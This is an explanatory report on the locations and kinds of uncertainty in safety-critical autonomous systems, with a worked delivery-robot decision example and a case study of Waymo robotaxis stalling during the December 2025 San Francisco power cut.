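# Where uncertainty arises in safety-critical systems: environment, goals, model and functions

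## What uncertainty is and the four places where it arises

A safety-critical system is one whose wrong behaviour can kill or injure people or do other serious harm. Examples include aircraft controls, driverless trains, industrial robots and many medical devices. The engineers who build such systems never know everything that affects how the systems will behave, and researchers have proposed many ways to classify these gaps in knowledge. One is by location, meaning the part of the system or its setting where the gap appears. In 2022, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich published the list of locations used here: the environment, the goals, the model and the functions, with resources as a fifth.

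Andreas Kreutz of the institute set out the list in two short Fraunhofer articles, *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* and *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2*. Simon Burton, who directed the institute's research on safety assurance, defined each location in one sentence in a lecture to German systems engineers.

In the lecture *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, Burton (2022) also explained why engineers want such a list now. Traditional safety work deals with malfunction. ISO 26262, the standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, covers hazards caused by random hardware failures or by design errors present from the start. But an automated car can hurt somebody while every part works as intended, if the intended behavior is not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses that case. Burton traces the problem to operating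 conditions too varied to predict, sensor noise, and heuristics and machine learning whose results nobody can fully foresee. All of these threaten safety through gaps in somebody's knowledge, which engineers cannot find by looking for broken parts.

### Uncertainty as a departure from complete knowledge

The institute borrowed its definition of uncertainty from policy analysis. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who use computer models to advise governments, defines uncertainty as "any deviation from the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge of the relevant system". Kreutz and Burton both quote this definition word for word.

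This definition is so wide that every real system involves some uncertainty, since nobody can reach the ideal. The useful question is where the uncertainty arises and how much it matters. More information does not always reduce it. Walker and colleagues point out that research into a complicated process can reveal gaps in knowledge that nobody had noticed.

The sentence above comes from the paper's abstract. The body of the paper words it differently, as a departure from "complete determinism", without mentioning knowledge. Read literally, the body's version describes the world, whereas the abstract's describes what somebody knows about it. The abstract's version is more useful to engineers because it leads them to ask whether the developers, the operator or the machine lacks the knowledge. Several awkward cases depend on the answer.

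Some software engineers prefer a narrower definition. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, adopts one from Danny Weyns, who counts a gap in knowledge as uncertainty only if it may lower confidence in decisions based on that knowledge. Not knowing the colour of a train's seats is uncertainty about the train under Walker's definition but not under Weyns's. The wider definition causes no problems as long as the engineer then checks which gaps could change a decision.

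### The loop: sense, interpret, decide, act

The four places where uncertainty arises are easiest to understand by looking at what an autonomous system does, such as a driverless train coming into a station. The train's cameras and radar take readings (sensing). Software turns the readings into a description of the situation, for example that the platform is clear, the stopping point is 180 metres away and the rails are wet (interpreting). The software then chooses how hard to brake (deciding), and the brakes grip (acting). The cycle then repeats with new readings. Throughout, the train is working towards a goal that people have set, such as stopping at the right place, on time, without hitting anyone.

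To interpret and decide, the software needs an internal model, a representation of the world that can include a map of the line, a table of braking distances and assumptions about how people on platforms move. "Model" here does not mean a language model, the kind of AI program that produces text.

Self-adaptive systems, which are programs that change their own configuration while running to keep meeting their goals, use a similar loop. In *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Troya and colleagues describe its stages as monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four stages draw on shared knowledge, typically models of the system and its surroundings. The Fraunhofer categories fit the loop well because they grew out of research on such software.

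*Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) explains why each step of the loop is harder for a machine than for the person it replaces. A human driver who sees someone leaning over the platform edge knows what that means, but a machine has to work out the state of the world from sensor values. It must also break a broad goal down into a plan, which extends further into the future than the corrections of an ordinary control system, so its predictions are less accurate. It compares possible plans by running them through its internal model. Even the effects of its own actions are hard to predict, because the planner uses simplified versions of them to keep the computation manageable.

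Uncertainty can arise in five locations in and around the loop. The environment is what lies outside the loop. The goals guide the loop, which uses the internal model for reference. The functions are the loop's four steps, and the resources are whatever those steps need to run.

### The five locations

Environment uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the conditions in which the system will work. Burton explicitly includes what people there will do, which is often the hardest part to predict. Fraunhofer gives two further sources. The setting may have too many variables to describe in full. It may also belong to several parties, as when robots from different manufacturers have to finish a job together and no developer knows how the others' machines will behave.

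Goal uncertainty covers gaps, conflicts and imprecision in what the system is told to achieve or avoid. Burton's definition refers to how people specify, model and derive goals, including safety goals. One source is vagueness. Another is an unnoticed dependency between goals. For example, a train operator may ask for both punctuality and gentle braking, but on a wet day the software cannot achieve both. Unless someone has ranked the two goals, their priority will depend on how the software happens to weigh them. Goals also change. Cámara and colleagues, in a table of sources taken from earlier work, distinguish between changes to existing goals, the addition of new goals, and old goals that stay in force after people have stopped caring about them.

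Model uncertainty is error or omission in the representation of the world, or of the system itself, on which the system or its designers rely. It has a built-in cause, for a model is useful precisely because it leaves things out, and for that reason it will never behave quite like the real thing. Fraunhofer lists the particular ways in which this goes wrong:

- The modellers abstract too much and drop a detail that mattered.
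- They do not understand a process well enough, so the model is incomplete.
- The world moves on and nobody updates the model, a condition that engineers call model drift.
- Two models of the same thing disagree and resist being reconciled.
- The model grows so complex that people can no longer understand or verify it.

Models can disagree even in ordinary systems. Cámara and colleagues give the example of a news website whose controller starts extra servers when traffic surges. The controller can measure the site's response time directly or calculate it from processor load and queue length. The two figures may differ, so there must be a way to choose between them.

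Function uncertainty is doubt about what the system's own operations, from perception to action, will do. Burton describes functions with "non-deterministic, inaccurate, or unexpected effects and side-effects". A non-deterministic function can give different results for the same input. A side effect is a change to the world beyond the intended result. The news website is an ordinary example, because its controller can start a new server but cannot predict exactly how long the start will take or how much it will speed up the site.

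Machine learning increases function uncertainty because developers cannot fully predict what a trained component will do. Function uncertainty also arises without machine learning. When several components share a task and each makes its own decisions, the whole system may show emergent behaviour, which nobody could have predicted from the parts. A software update may change a function that developers thought they understood. After a fault, the system may be unable to tell which of its parts has failed, and therefore what it can still do.

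Resource uncertainty is doubt about whether the components, computing power or staff that the system needs will be available. For example, a processor may have failed or be in use by another task. Fraunhofer adds that complex systems cannot be synchronised in real time, so their parts may act on different information about which resources are free.

Hardware failure appears under both functions and resources in these texts, and neither Kreutz nor Burton comments on the overlap. The descriptions of these two sources of uncertainty suggest a sensible way to separate the cases. The uncertainty concerns resources when a component is lost or may be lost. It concerns functions when something is wrong and the system cannot locate the fault, because diagnosis is one of the system's operations.

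### Two rules for doubtful cases

Uncertainty involving sensors is hard to place on the list. For example, a camera on the train may fail to pick out a person in fog. The fog is part of the environment, but the camera is part of the train.

In Fraunhofer's account, environment uncertainty concerns how familiar the developers are with the system's setting. The system's perception of that setting counts as a function, as action does. If the developers knew that the station gets fog and the detector still misses people in it, the uncertainty lies in a function, and somebody has to improve or replace the detector. If nobody on the project had discovered that steam from a laundry drifts across the platform every morning, the uncertainty lies in the environment, and somebody has to go and look at the station.

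Kreutz does not always follow this rule. His first article's example of environment uncertainty is the many borderline situations that automated cars have difficulty perceiving, such as road markings that differ from region to region. Under his rule, not knowing which markings exist in a region is environment uncertainty, but misreading a marking that the developers had on their list is function uncertainty.

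Writers draw the line in different places, so a rule is needed. *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) puts noise in sensing under the environment. *Safe AI* (2022) refers to uncertainties in the perception and decision-making functions, which agrees with Kreutz, and Cámara and colleagues give faulty sensors as their first example of uncertainty in a function. No fact settles where the line belongs, so the case for the Fraunhofer rule is practical. Without it, nearly every error of perception could go under the environment, because there is always something there that the sensor failed to register, and that category would absorb half of the others.

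Burton defines model uncertainty as a failure to model adequately "the system, its environment, or the behavior thereof", and does not say who did the modelling. The definition therefore covers the internal model the train uses as it brakes, the simulation in which its designers tested the software years earlier, and the hazard analysis in which they listed what could go wrong. That breadth is reasonable, since omitting wet leaves from a simulation can do as much harm as omitting them from a braking table. However, "the model was wrong" could then refer to a model used by either the train or its designers.

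It also brings the model close to the environment, because whatever the developers do not know about the setting will be missing from their models too. The descriptions of the individual sources help separate the two. In the table that Cámara and colleagues reproduce, both abstraction and incompleteness are omissions the modellers knew about, made either for simplicity or because they lacked the knowledge to fill the gap. It seems fair to place a case under the model when somebody knew the thing was there but the representation omits or distorts it, and under the environment when nobody knew the setting contained it. This distinction settles most cases, but not all.

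### Type, level and time

Location is one of four dimensions in Fraunhofer's classification, along with the type of uncertainty, its level, and when it emerges. Some schemes have many more, such as the twelve in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), but these four recur most often.

Type describes whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from processes that are inherently random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that somebody could in principle gather. Walker and colleagues explain the difference with a coin. If the coin is fair, we know that heads will come up half the time but can't predict the next throw, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin may be bent, we also don't know how often heads will come up, and that uncertainty is epistemic. A few thousand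 throws would show how often heads comes up, but the next throw would be no easier to predict. More research can therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty, but designers have to leave a margin for aleatoric uncertainty.

The same location can have uncertainty of both types, chance and ignorance. Walker and colleagues recommend filling in a matrix with a row for each location and columns for level and type, and they warn that a single row may need entries of both types. *Uncertainties in the Modeling of Self-adaptive Systems* (Perez-Palacin and Mirandola, 2014) gives the example of a video application that depends on outside servers. Its model of the world includes the probability that each server is reachable. One server was reachable 99.29 per cent of the time over the 209 days in its log, and that figure involves both types of uncertainty. Whether the server will be up when a user presses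 play is a matter of chance, but we also don't know whether the figure is still right, because the server's engineers may since have fixed the bugs behind the outages, or moved on to other projects and let the server decline.

The driverless train can supply a pair for every location:

| Location | Chance (aleatoric) | Missing knowledge (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A passenger stumbles over the platform edge | The developers never learned that one stretch of track floods |
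| Goals | The operator reorders its priorities after an event nobody could predict | Nobody has settled whether punctuality outranks gentle braking |
| Model | Rail grip varies by the hour, and the model holds only an average | The braking table dates from before the new wheels |
| Functions | The same brake command gives slightly different stopping distances | An update changed the obstacle detector, and nobody has tested the effect |
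| Resources | A radio unit fails at random | Nobody has measured the peak load on the onboard computer |

The weakest entry is the one for aleatoric uncertainty about goals. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola classify uncertainty about a system's objectives as epistemic only, which is understandable because one can usually ask what the objectives are. The entry stands if, like Fraunhofer, one counts the unpredictability of human behaviour as aleatoric, because people set the goals. Elsewhere, the type can depend on the point of view. What an application has learned from limited data is uncertain to the application because it lacks better data, but the same learned behaviour looks partly random to its user. Walker and colleagues concede that the choice of type often comes down to convenience and judgement.

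The level of uncertainty is how much we know about what we don't know. Walker and colleagues use a scale from complete knowledge, which nobody has, to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty is near the top of the scale and can be expressed in probabilities. Scenario uncertainty is lower, because we can list what might happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely each outcome is. Recognised ignorance is lower still: we know that we don't understand the mechanism, and we have little basis even for listing scenarios. In total ignorance, we don't know that there is anything to know.

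At the statistical level, a probability calculated from a model depends on the assumptions that the model describes the phenomenon reasonably well and that the data behind it resemble the conditions in which people will use it. Where either assumption fails, the uncertainty is deeper than statistical, and the calculated probability deserves less attention than it usually gets.

Burton shortens the scale to statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and lack of awareness. According to Burton, only statistical uncertainties can be added up by a system as it runs, so that it can act more cautiously when the total is high. When a system lacks awareness that its knowledge is uncertain, the remedy has to come from outside, for example from a person or a separate monitor. Perez-Palacin and Mirandola are a little more hopeful, because a program that regularly compares its model's predictions with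 what it measures will sometimes find a disagreement and so detect that something in the model is wrong. The program remains unaware between checks, which may be tolerable for streaming video, but for a train it depends on how far the train travels in that time.

The last dimension is time. Uncertainty can enter at any stage of a system's life and, if nobody removes it, carries over into later stages. In Fraunhofer's example, the developers misunderstand the setting before anyone writes code, so they write the wrong requirements, and years later the finished system makes bad decisions in operation. An investigator who locates an uncertainty therefore knows where it appeared but not what caused it, because the source may lie in another part of the system or date from many years earlier.

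Kreutz reports that researchers at the institute used the classification to work out which tests they needed to confirm the resilience of a logistics robot. This is encouraging, but it is the institute's own one-sentence account, and Kreutz does not say whether the researchers would have missed any of those tests without the classification.

### Where the list came from

The Fraunhofer list is the latest in a line that begins with Walker and colleagues, whose five locations of uncertainty were all inside a model built for policy advice. They named the context (what the model includes and which question it answers), the model itself (its structure and computer code), the inputs, the parameters, and the outcome, where the other uncertainties accumulate. They deliberately left out goals because they were writing about the uncertainty that modellers face, and they thought that how to value an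 outcome when objectives conflict was a matter for policymakers. In 2014 Perez-Palacin and Mirandola adapted the scheme to self-adaptive software and reduced it to context, structure and input parameters. They merged inputs with parameters and treated the outcome as the combined effect of the other uncertainties rather than as a location. They also excluded whatever could hardly exist in the model itself, such as a mistake in the algorithm that solves it, which removed most of what Walker and colleagues had called technical uncertainty.

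In 2017, Mahdavi-Hezavehi, Avgeriou and Weyns made a larger change in *A Classification Framework of Uncertainty in Architecture-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* by locating uncertainty across a whole system instead of only within a model. Their six locations, as Cámara and colleagues reproduce them, are the model, the adaptation functions, the goals, the environment, the resources and the managed system. Most of the locations earlier writers had distinguished now fell under the model, and goals appeared for the first time. The managed system is the part that does the job, such as a network of sensors collecting data, while the adaptation functions belong to a second layer that monitors and adjusts it. The Fraunhofer texts keep five of the six, shortening "adaptation functions" to "functions" and dropping the managed system. Neither Kreutz nor Burton explains the change, but their list almost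 certainly derives from the 2017 one, because model drift, multiple owners and dependencies between goals reappear under the same headings. The managed system was probably dropped because a driverless train has no clear line between the part that does the job and the part that adapts it. Without that location, the machinery has no heading of its own, so engineers have to divide the uncertainty about a worn brake among three locations: its uneven response is function uncertainty, a braking table that ignores the wear is model uncertainty, and the chance of losing the brake altogether is resource uncertainty.

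## A delivery robot worked through with numbers

This example and its numbers are invented. A small delivery robot stands at a kerb without a traffic light and must cross or wait. In each of the four main locations of uncertainty, a single gap in knowledge can change crossing from the right choice to the wrong one.

Real robots face this decision. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) describes delivery by pavement robot as moving from trials into ordinary city logistics. In *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017), Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from five seconds of radar and laser data whether a robot could cross safely. They trained it on two crossings with traffic lights in Freiburg and tested it on a zebra crossing not included in the training data. Human labellers agreed with 98.6% of its "safe" classifications, and it identified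 82.8% of the situations they had labelled safe. Wrongly classifying a road as safe is the more serious error because a car could hit the robot, whereas the opposite error only wastes time, and a robot on the pavement can usually wait.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

In our invented example, the probability that a car is coming when the robot reaches the kerb is 0.1. The robot's sensor detects 95% of cars and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the road is empty. The owners rate the harm of a collision at 1,000 and the harm of waiting at 10, on a scale of their choosing. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that crossing in front of a car always causes a collision.

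The robot looks and gets no alert. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once some evidence is in:

P(car | no alert) = P(no alert | car) × P(car) ÷ P(no alert)

The calculation takes four steps:

1. A car is coming and the sensor misses it: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.
2. The road is empty and there is no false alarm: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
3. The total probability of no alert is 0.005 + 0.81 = 0.815.
4. The share of that total with a car in it is 0.005 ÷ 0.815 = 0.0061.

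The expected loss from crossing is this probability times the loss from a collision, or 6.1. Waiting has a loss of 10, so the robot crosses. After an alert, the same calculation gives a 0.51 chance of a car and an expected loss from crossing of about 514, so the robot waits. Nearly half of all alerts are false, but this matters little because a false alert causes a loss of only 10.

Crossing after no alert stays the better choice until the chance of a car, before the robot looks, reaches about 0.154.

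### One change at a time

**Environment.** The owners send the robot to a street where nobody has counted the traffic. The chance of a car there is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal odds, which averages 0.25. With no alert, the chance of a car is now 0.0125 ÷ 0.6875 = 0.0182. The expected loss from crossing is therefore 18.2, compared with 10 from waiting, so the robot should wait. If the robot knew the street was quiet, the expected loss from crossing would be 6.1 and it should cross. If it knew the street was busy, the loss would be 35.7 and it should wait. Knowing which street it was on would therefore reduce its expected loss after no alert from 10 to about 7.7, so the owners should pay at most about 2.3 per decision to find out.

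**Model.** The street carries traffic in both directions, as the city's plan shows, but the robot's map shows only one. The true chance of a car is 0.2. If the sensor covers both directions equally well, the chance of a car after no alert is 0.0137 and the loss is 13.7. The robot still starts from 0.1, computes a loss of 6.1, and crosses. This case belongs under the model because somebody knew about the second direction but the map omits it.

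**Goals.** The engineers set the loss from a collision at 1,000 without asking the owners, who would have set it at 2,000. The chance of a car is still 0.0061, but with the owners' figure the expected loss from crossing is 12.3. The robot has every fact about the street right, but it crosses when its owners would want it to wait.

**Functions.** The drive stalls in 2% of crossings, and half the stalls end in a collision with a car that arrives later. That adds about 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 to the loss, for a total of about 16. A better sensor or map would not reduce this added loss.

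The errors differ in who is placed to notice them:

| Location | True loss from crossing | Loss the robot computes | Who could notice, and from what | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 18.2 | 18.2 if the designers entered both rates, 6.1 if they entered only 0.1 | Anyone who counts cars at the kerb, or the robot, from how often it gets alerts | A traffic count at different hours |
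| Model | 13.7 | 6.1 | A map-maker with the city's plan, or an engineer who compares logged alerts with the number predicted | A corrected map |
| Goals | 12.3 | 6.1 | The owners, once somebody shows them what the robot will do in close cases | Asking them before the robot goes out |
| Functions | About 16 | 6.1 | A maintenance engineer, from the drive's logs | A repair, or a planner that allows for stalls |

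The robot can compute the right loss without any correction only in the environment row, because there the designers knew what they were uncertain about and could enter it as a probability.

### Why the robot's own confidence score misses the model and goal errors

Suppose the robot reports a confidence score with each decision. The obvious score is the probability that the road is clear, 99.4% in the original example. A wrong map or a wrong collision cost leaves the score at 99.4%, because the robot does the same arithmetic on the same inputs. With the wrong map, the true probability is 98.6%. With the wrong collision cost, the true probability is still 99.4%, and the error is in the cost. A more sophisticated formula would not help if it used the same inputs, because the score would still lack whatever the robot's internal model omits.

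*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores for a robot's confidence in itself, using the example of a doughnut truck that must reach its customer without meeting a motorcycle gang. It splits the truck's confidence into five indicators: the outcomes it can expect, the quality of its planning algorithm, the validity of its model, the match with what the user wants, and its past record. The paper gives methods for computing only the first two. Both methods take the truck's model as given, including rewards and penalties that Israelsen and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily for illustration.

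To check whether the model is valid, they propose a goodness-of-fit test, which calculates how probable the truck's logged experience would be if its model were true. The same test works at the kerb. The sensor should give an alert on 18.5% of looks if the chance of a car is 0.1, and on 27% if it is 0.2. If the model assumes 0.1 but the true chance is 0.2, 200 looks will produce about 54 alerts instead of the expected 37. Chance alone would usually move the count by only five or six, so an engineer who compares the two counts will see that something is wrong.

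But the log is not enough to identify what is wrong. A sensor whose false-alarm rate had drifted from 10% to 19.4% would also give about 54 alerts, even if the map were correct. In that case the expected loss after no alert is only 6.8 and the robot should go on crossing, whereas it should wait if traffic is missing from the map. Somebody has to check the camera footage to find out whether cars caused the extra alerts. The test also needs a log, so, as Israelsen and colleagues note, the truck cannot run it before its first delivery in a new road network.

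The goal error would not show up in a log of this kind, because cars, alerts and crossings all occur as often as the robot predicts, and the 2,000 exists only in the owners' heads. Israelsen and colleagues divide a system's match with user intent into correctness (whether it ranks outcomes as the user would) and coverage (whether its description of the task includes everything the user cares about). They knew of no technique that could answer the basic questions about coverage, though existing methods for inferring preferences could help with correctness.

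*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to make a robot rely less on its stated goal. The robot treats the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, and takes into account the conditions in which the designer tested that goal. If two goals would have produced much the same behaviour in those tests, the robot treats them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

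Suppose the engineers tested our robot on a street where a car comes one time in fifty. It would have crossed after every look without an alert and waited after every alert, whether the penalty for a collision was 1,000 or 2,000, so the tests could not have shown which figure was right. A robot that gives the two figures equal odds works with an average of 1,500, computes a loss of 9.2, and still crosses, so doubt about the goal is not enough by itself to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine inference about the designer's goal with risk-averse planning, which here means giving more weight to the 2,000, and the robot then waits or asks. In their simulated grid world, a robot that took its reward literally drove through lava, a terrain its designer had never considered, while the cautious one went around it. The method still needs a list of goals that the designer might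 have meant, and if our robot's list stopped at 1,500, it would cross.

### The kerb as a decision process

Engineers can model problems like this one as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) builds this up from the simpler Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the robot's available actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, usually with a reward or cost attached. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The process is partially observable when the robot cannot see the state and gets only observations, such as an alert, whose probabilities depend on the state.

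The robot therefore works with a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard update. The robot first uses the probabilities of change to carry its old belief forward. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The four steps at the kerb apply this update to a single look, with the 0.1 already carried forward.

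A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The action can be to wait and look again, which the kerb example leaves out. Badings and colleagues report that, for a fully observable process, a computer can find a policy with the best expected reward in time polynomial in the size of the problem. No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP, so engineers use approximations.

The table below matches the locations of uncertainty with the parts of a POMDP. This mapping is original to this report, and others are possible.

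| Part of the POMDP | At the kerb | Location |
|---|---|---|
| States, and how they begin and change without the robot | A car is coming with probability 0.1 | Environment |
| Rewards or costs | 1,000 for a collision, 10 for waiting | Goals |
| Probabilities of observations | 95% of cars caught, 10% false alarms | Functions (sensing) |
| Effects of actions | The robot gets across, or stalls | Functions (acting) |
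| All the entries above, as the robot stores them | One direction of traffic on the map | Model |

The last row overlaps with the others because a POMDP is itself a model, so any wrong entry in it could be called a model error, including the missing stalls and the 1,000. The other headings are still useful because they indicate whom to ask for the right value: the owners, the engineer who maintains the drive, or somebody who knows the street. Resources have no row because the POMDP describes the problem and leaves out the computer that has to solve it. A shortage of computing time leads to a poor policy, which Israelsen and colleagues' indicator of planning quality is meant to detect.

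### Planning with alternative outcomes

The planner at the kerb was wrong about the drive because it treated reaching the other side as the only possible result of setting out to cross. One remedy is to give the action more than one possible result. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) does this for Tumato, a planning program that works out in advance what a robot should do in every state.

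Each action in this version has one nominal outcome, the intended one, and may have several alternative outcomes, which have no probabilities assigned. The planner allows an action only if every outcome satisfies all the safety rules. When it plans how to reach the goal, it considers only the nominal outcome, because a robot should not rely on a lucky accident. One example is a robot on a grid whose outermost cells are dangerous. When the robot moves right, it may drift into the row above or below. The planner permits the move from the middle row but forbids it one row up or down, where the same drift could end in a dangerous cell.

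Vermaelen and Holvoet also applied the method to a mobile factory robot that carries workpieces on a small conveyor belt. The planner took two to three seconds on an ordinary computer for a model with 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds for one with 2,688 states and 18 actions.

For the robot's decision at the kerb, the designers would add "stalled in the road" as an alternative outcome of crossing. If a safety rule forbids that state, the planner never lets the robot cross, however rare stalls are. A planner that minimises expected loss would let it cross if the stall rate were below about 0.8%. The stricter planner would report that it could find no safe policy, and the designers would then have to change something, for example by fitting a backup motor or choosing crossings with an island in the middle.

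Vermaelen and Holvoet left out probabilities because alternative outcomes happen too rarely to estimate their frequency well. They accept that a Markov decision process is the better tool when accurate figures exist. Both approaches require somebody to have thought of each outcome in advance. If an outside force puts the robot in a state that no listed outcome leads to, their policy contains instructions for getting back to safety, but it cannot guarantee that the robot was safe in the meantime.

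### Planning with ranges instead of exact probabilities

Designers often have some data but not enough to give the planner an exact probability. They can give it a range instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a game between the robot and an imaginary opponent called nature. The robot picks actions to get the best result, while nature picks probabilities within the ranges to make the result as bad as possible. The best policy is the one that does best against the worst permitted probabilities.

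Nature's choice is limited because the probabilities of an action's outcomes must add up to one. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the robot's goal is to reach the first state, the worst-case probability is 0.6, not 0.5, because the second probability cannot exceed 0.4.

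If the rate at the kerb could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the worst case is 0.4, where the loss is 35.7, so the robot waits. It also waited under the equal odds used earlier, but the two methods lead to different decisions if the busy street is unlikely. With a one in twenty chance of the higher rate, the expected loss is about 7.2. A robot that uses the expected loss would then cross, while one that plans for the worst case would still wait.

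<br>

More data narrows the range. Suppose an engineer looks at the road at independent moments and sees a car 10% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Badings and colleagues describe, limits how far the observed rate is likely to be from the true rate. After about 740 looks, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is within 0.05 of the observed one, and so no higher than 0.15. The worst-case loss is then 9.7, and the robot may cross. Badings and colleagues warn that the inequality is usually very conservative, so fewer looks might be enough. It also assumes that the true rate stays the same. If a new school opens nearby and changes the traffic, the old counts no longer reflect the current rate. One response is to discard data older than a set age.

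Planners usually assume that each probability can vary within its range independently of the others. Suppose the robot can take either of two streets, and drivers who avoid one use the other. The streets are then never both busy, but a planner that treats the two ranges as independent prepares for that case and may keep the robot at home. Engineers accept this extra caution because the usual problems can be solved in polynomial time with independent ranges but are NP-hard with linked ones, so large cases may take far too long. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) still adopts independence as the standard assumption. Existing software can compute robust policies under this assumption when the probabilities are given as intervals, and *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) names the programs PRISM and Storm.

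Sometimes nobody can supply a range, for instance because nobody knows how quickly a sensor will wear. Kraske and colleagues instead take a finished policy and calculate how far the sensor's probabilities can depart from the design figures before the policy's performance falls below a chosen threshold. Worst-case performance never improves as the permitted departure grows, so a program can narrow down the limit by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. They solved problems with tens of thousands of states this way. The kerb example can be solved by hand. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, crossing after no alert remains the better choice until the share of cars the sensor detects falls from 95% to about 91.8%. The maintenance engineer can test the sensor against that figure.

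Neither method makes up for an event missing from the model. Badings and colleagues point out that planning with ranges generally assumes that the designers know which transitions are possible and are unsure only of their probabilities. With a range of 0.05 to 0.15, based on a careful count of cars in the one direction shown on the map, the robot would still have crossed the two-way street.

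## Environment: robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. One of them held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's engineers knew that traffic lights sometimes fail, and they had given the cars a rule for dark signals that had worked in smaller outages. But they did not know what would happen when hundreds of cars had to use it on the same afternoon.

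### The outage and the stopped cars

The utility, PG&E, said the main failure occurred at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. CBS News reported that the first outage of the day began at about 9:40 am. At 5:41 pm, PG&E counted 125,558 customers without power, or 30.3% of its customers in the city, according to Mission Local (2025). Most of those affected had power again six to eight hours after the main failure, but about 21,000 still had none on Sunday morning.

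Waymo gave its account three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes the software also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. During the outage, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

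The blog post did not give the number of stalled cars. On 9 January 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, asked for it, and Waymo's representative declined to provide it, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to go and fetch it.

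The 1,593 is the number of stops, not cars. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026, but that is nearly twice as many as were in the area. The summary also gives at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's figure, since 63 is 4% of 1,593. Many of the stops may have had nothing to do with dark signals, because Waymo's total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been only about one for every four or five crossings, and the true proportion must be lower.

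### What the stops did to emergency services

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments as well. It found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Combining the accounts gives this order of events:

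| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins | PG&E |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for the area of Natoma and 7th Streets, where it arrives 40 minutes late because of a stopped car | SFMTA |
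| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and one is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already on the road still had to leave it. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time for this because emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average. Seven of the 42 incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

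SFMTA believes that these records understate the problem, because staff in an emergency put their main duties before paperwork. It also concedes that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the outage itself. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four incidents in which they did so. Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours may still be right, because the car outside the substation at 2:20 pm could have stopped for another reason.

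### How the requests overwhelmed the staff

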